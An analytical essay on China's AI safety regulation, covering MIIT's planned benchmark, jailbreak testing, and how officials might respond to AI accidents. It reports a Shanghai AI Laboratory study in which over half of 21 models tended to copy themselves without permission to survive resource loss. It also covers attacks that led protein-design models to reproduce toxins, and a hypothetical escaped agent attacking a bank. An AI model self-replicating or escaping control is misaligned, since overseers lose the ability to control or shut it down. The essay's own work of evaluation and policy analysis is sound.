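MIIT's benchmark is the newest official attempt to measure AI safety, and it seems to measure mostly what earlier attempts did. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the ministry is recruiting firms and experts to help build it. The centre thinks that existing frameworks can't meet complex governance needs and wants a standard platform on which firms can show compliance.

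The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It includes 31 risks in five categories, as does the filing standard, so the centre has probably reused the standard's list. Automated tests will give models many unusual inputs, and people will check the results for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A model could do very well on all of these tests and still be highly capable of hacking computer systems.

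The platform could still be useful, because a centre that can run thousands of automated tests on every leading model has solved part of the practical problem and could later add a simulated network for testing hacking skills. Purchasing would probably be the first channel to use the results, since some public tenders already give points for certificates from MIIT's think tank and a buyer could add the new benchmark without asking the CAC. The filing could include the test once TC260 had written it into a technical document.

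Chinese researchers also have early tests for the two dangers that officials find hardest to measure. Concordia AI describes a study in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory examined whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. In one scenario the agent's workload suddenly rose, and in another it was losing the computing resources it needed to run. The researchers checked whether the agent noticed the problem, decided to copy itself, succeeded, and then confirmed that the copy had helped. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

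In both scenarios, making a copy was a fairly sensible way to keep a service running, so the result doesn't show that the models would make one if clearly told not to. But a regulator could already require the test, with that instruction added.

For biology, researchers from Peking University and several other Chinese and American universities built a test called SafeProtein from 429 known toxins and viral proteins. They tried to get protein-design models to reproduce dangerous proteins, and the best attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time. These models are specialist tools that the public rarely uses, so the CAC's filing would probably miss most of them. Producing a harmful sequence on a computer is much easier than making the protein and using it to hurt people.

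Good tests wouldn't lead to limits by themselves, as CAICT's hacking results have shown, but they would shorten the wait for limits after one of the other triggers. The first draft regulation after the gene-editing scandal took more than seven years to become law, while the CAC had rules in place less than nine months after ChatGPT's release because it had a procedure ready. A hacking test with an official threshold, even a voluntary one, would bring the response to frontier risk closer to the CAC's speed. The sign to look for is a maximum score for models, with a consequence for exceeding it.

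### Distrust, secrecy and more content control

In September China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down AI, so its officials may resist any measure that looks like a concession to Anthropic. The ministry's position softened a little within a day. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson, said on 15 September that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control, according to Yicai. Guo added that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone. Asked about biological weapons, Guo promised to prevent misuse in general and pointed to Framework 3.0. These statements leave room for rules that Beijing can present as its own.

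An accident could also make officials more secretive. When two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, propaganda officials told newspapers not to look into the causes. Yet the government cut train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines, so secrecy and real safety measures can go together. The state ran all the trains, so it could repair them without telling outsiders. After an AI accident, however, half a dozen competing developers would each need to know what had gone wrong, and so would foreign laboratories with similar models.

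Officials might instead treat the accident as another reason to police content. Concordia AI's example of a top-level incident under TC260's emergency guidelines is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. If an escaped agent posted thousands of political messages while it attacked a bank, the CAC would know how to deal with the messages. It could demand stricter filters within days and claim to have responded, while referring the question of how the agent escaped to a committee.

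This makes the foreign demonstrations more valuable than they look, though they put less pressure on officials than an accident at home would. In its September review, Xinhua told Chinese readers about an intrusion by an Anthropic model as well as the one in Australia, and reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety and alignment standards. Chinese officials and engineers can discuss those cases openly. If a model escaped at Moonshot or DeepSeek, the CAC would probably contact the company well before Xinhua ran a story, and the company's rivals might never learn how the model had escaped.
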